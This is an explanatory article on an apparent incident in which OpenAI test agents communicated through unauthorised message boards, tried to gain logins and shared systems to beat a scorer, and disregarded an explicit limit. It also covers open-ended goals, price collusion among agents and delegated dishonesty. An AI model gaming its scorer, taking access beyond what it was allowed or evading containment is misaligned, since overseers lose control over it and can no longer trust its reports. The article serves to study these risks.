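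This resembles the models Cotra described in 2022, which learn to do whatever earns the best score. It is also relevant to the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources. The investigators used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, and 66 as having a broader interest in gaining logins or shared computer systems. Some agents also took risks with their own tasks to get information that would help the others. But everything the investigators describe was aimed at passing a test, with no sign of a goal beyond it. The incident is evidence that agents may gather access in pursuit of a modest goal, but it gives little support to the idea that they want power over people.

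It isn't clear how typical the behaviour was. OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 that used the messages were at most 6 percent. The others may have had solvable tasks or never discovered the messages. But more than 90 percent of those active on the message board during the attack took part. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

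The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They say they can't rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, misled them. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information from the report, but METR and Redwood took no payment for the assessment.

OpenAI had seen something like this before. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. In early July, after their activity caused a breakdown, the company paused a number of tests, fixed the flaw they had exploited and erased their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way to communicate. The fix had not removed their reason for looking for one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers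 don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

Besides an end, a bounded task therefore needs an acceptable way to give up, such as an instruction to report that the job can't be done. It also needs a scorer that doesn't treat an honest report as a failure, and limits on time and computing. Some of OpenAI's agents had budgets that let them run for days, so they had plenty of time to look for other methods after the permitted one failed.

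### Who sets the goals, and whether limits hold

Companies, rather than their users, have set the open-ended goals with the widest reach so far, such as maximising engagement on Twitter. The clearest examples of agents being given open-ended goals come from researchers who wanted to see what would happen. Ordinary customers appear to ask mostly for tasks that have an end point, although the best usage data come from one company's programming tool and were eight months old in October 2026.

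The claim that people will give advanced AI open-ended goals would be true even if only a few companies with a lot of money and a capable model did so. Businesses already pursue profit without an upper limit, and many are handing more work to AI agents. It isn't known whether they will give agents the whole goal or keep dividing it into tasks for which an employee is responsible. Soltes thinks the simplest rule might be to hold managers responsible for what their agents do. He adds that much of the promised efficiency disappears if a person has to be involved in every decision.

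If companies do pass on the goal, they will presumably attach some rules. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Profit was scaled so that 0 is what sellers earn under ordinary competition and 1 is what a monopoly would earn. Agents told to maximise profit averaged 0.202, though this varied a good deal between runs. Agents also told to avoid collusion averaged 0.000, so this single rule seems to have removed the extra profit entirely.

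In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people delegated tasks in which cheating earned more money. Language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. At OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents disregarded an explicit limit that they had understood and discussed.

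The results may differ partly because an agent that avoids collusion can still set a price and sell something, while many of OpenAI's agents couldn't both obey the rules and do their job. Perhaps stated limits work fairly well only when an agent can succeed without breaking them. This is only a guess from a few studies with different models and tasks. But if it is right, open-ended goals are especially hard to limit with words, because an agent told to make as much money as possible can always make a little more by breaking a rule.
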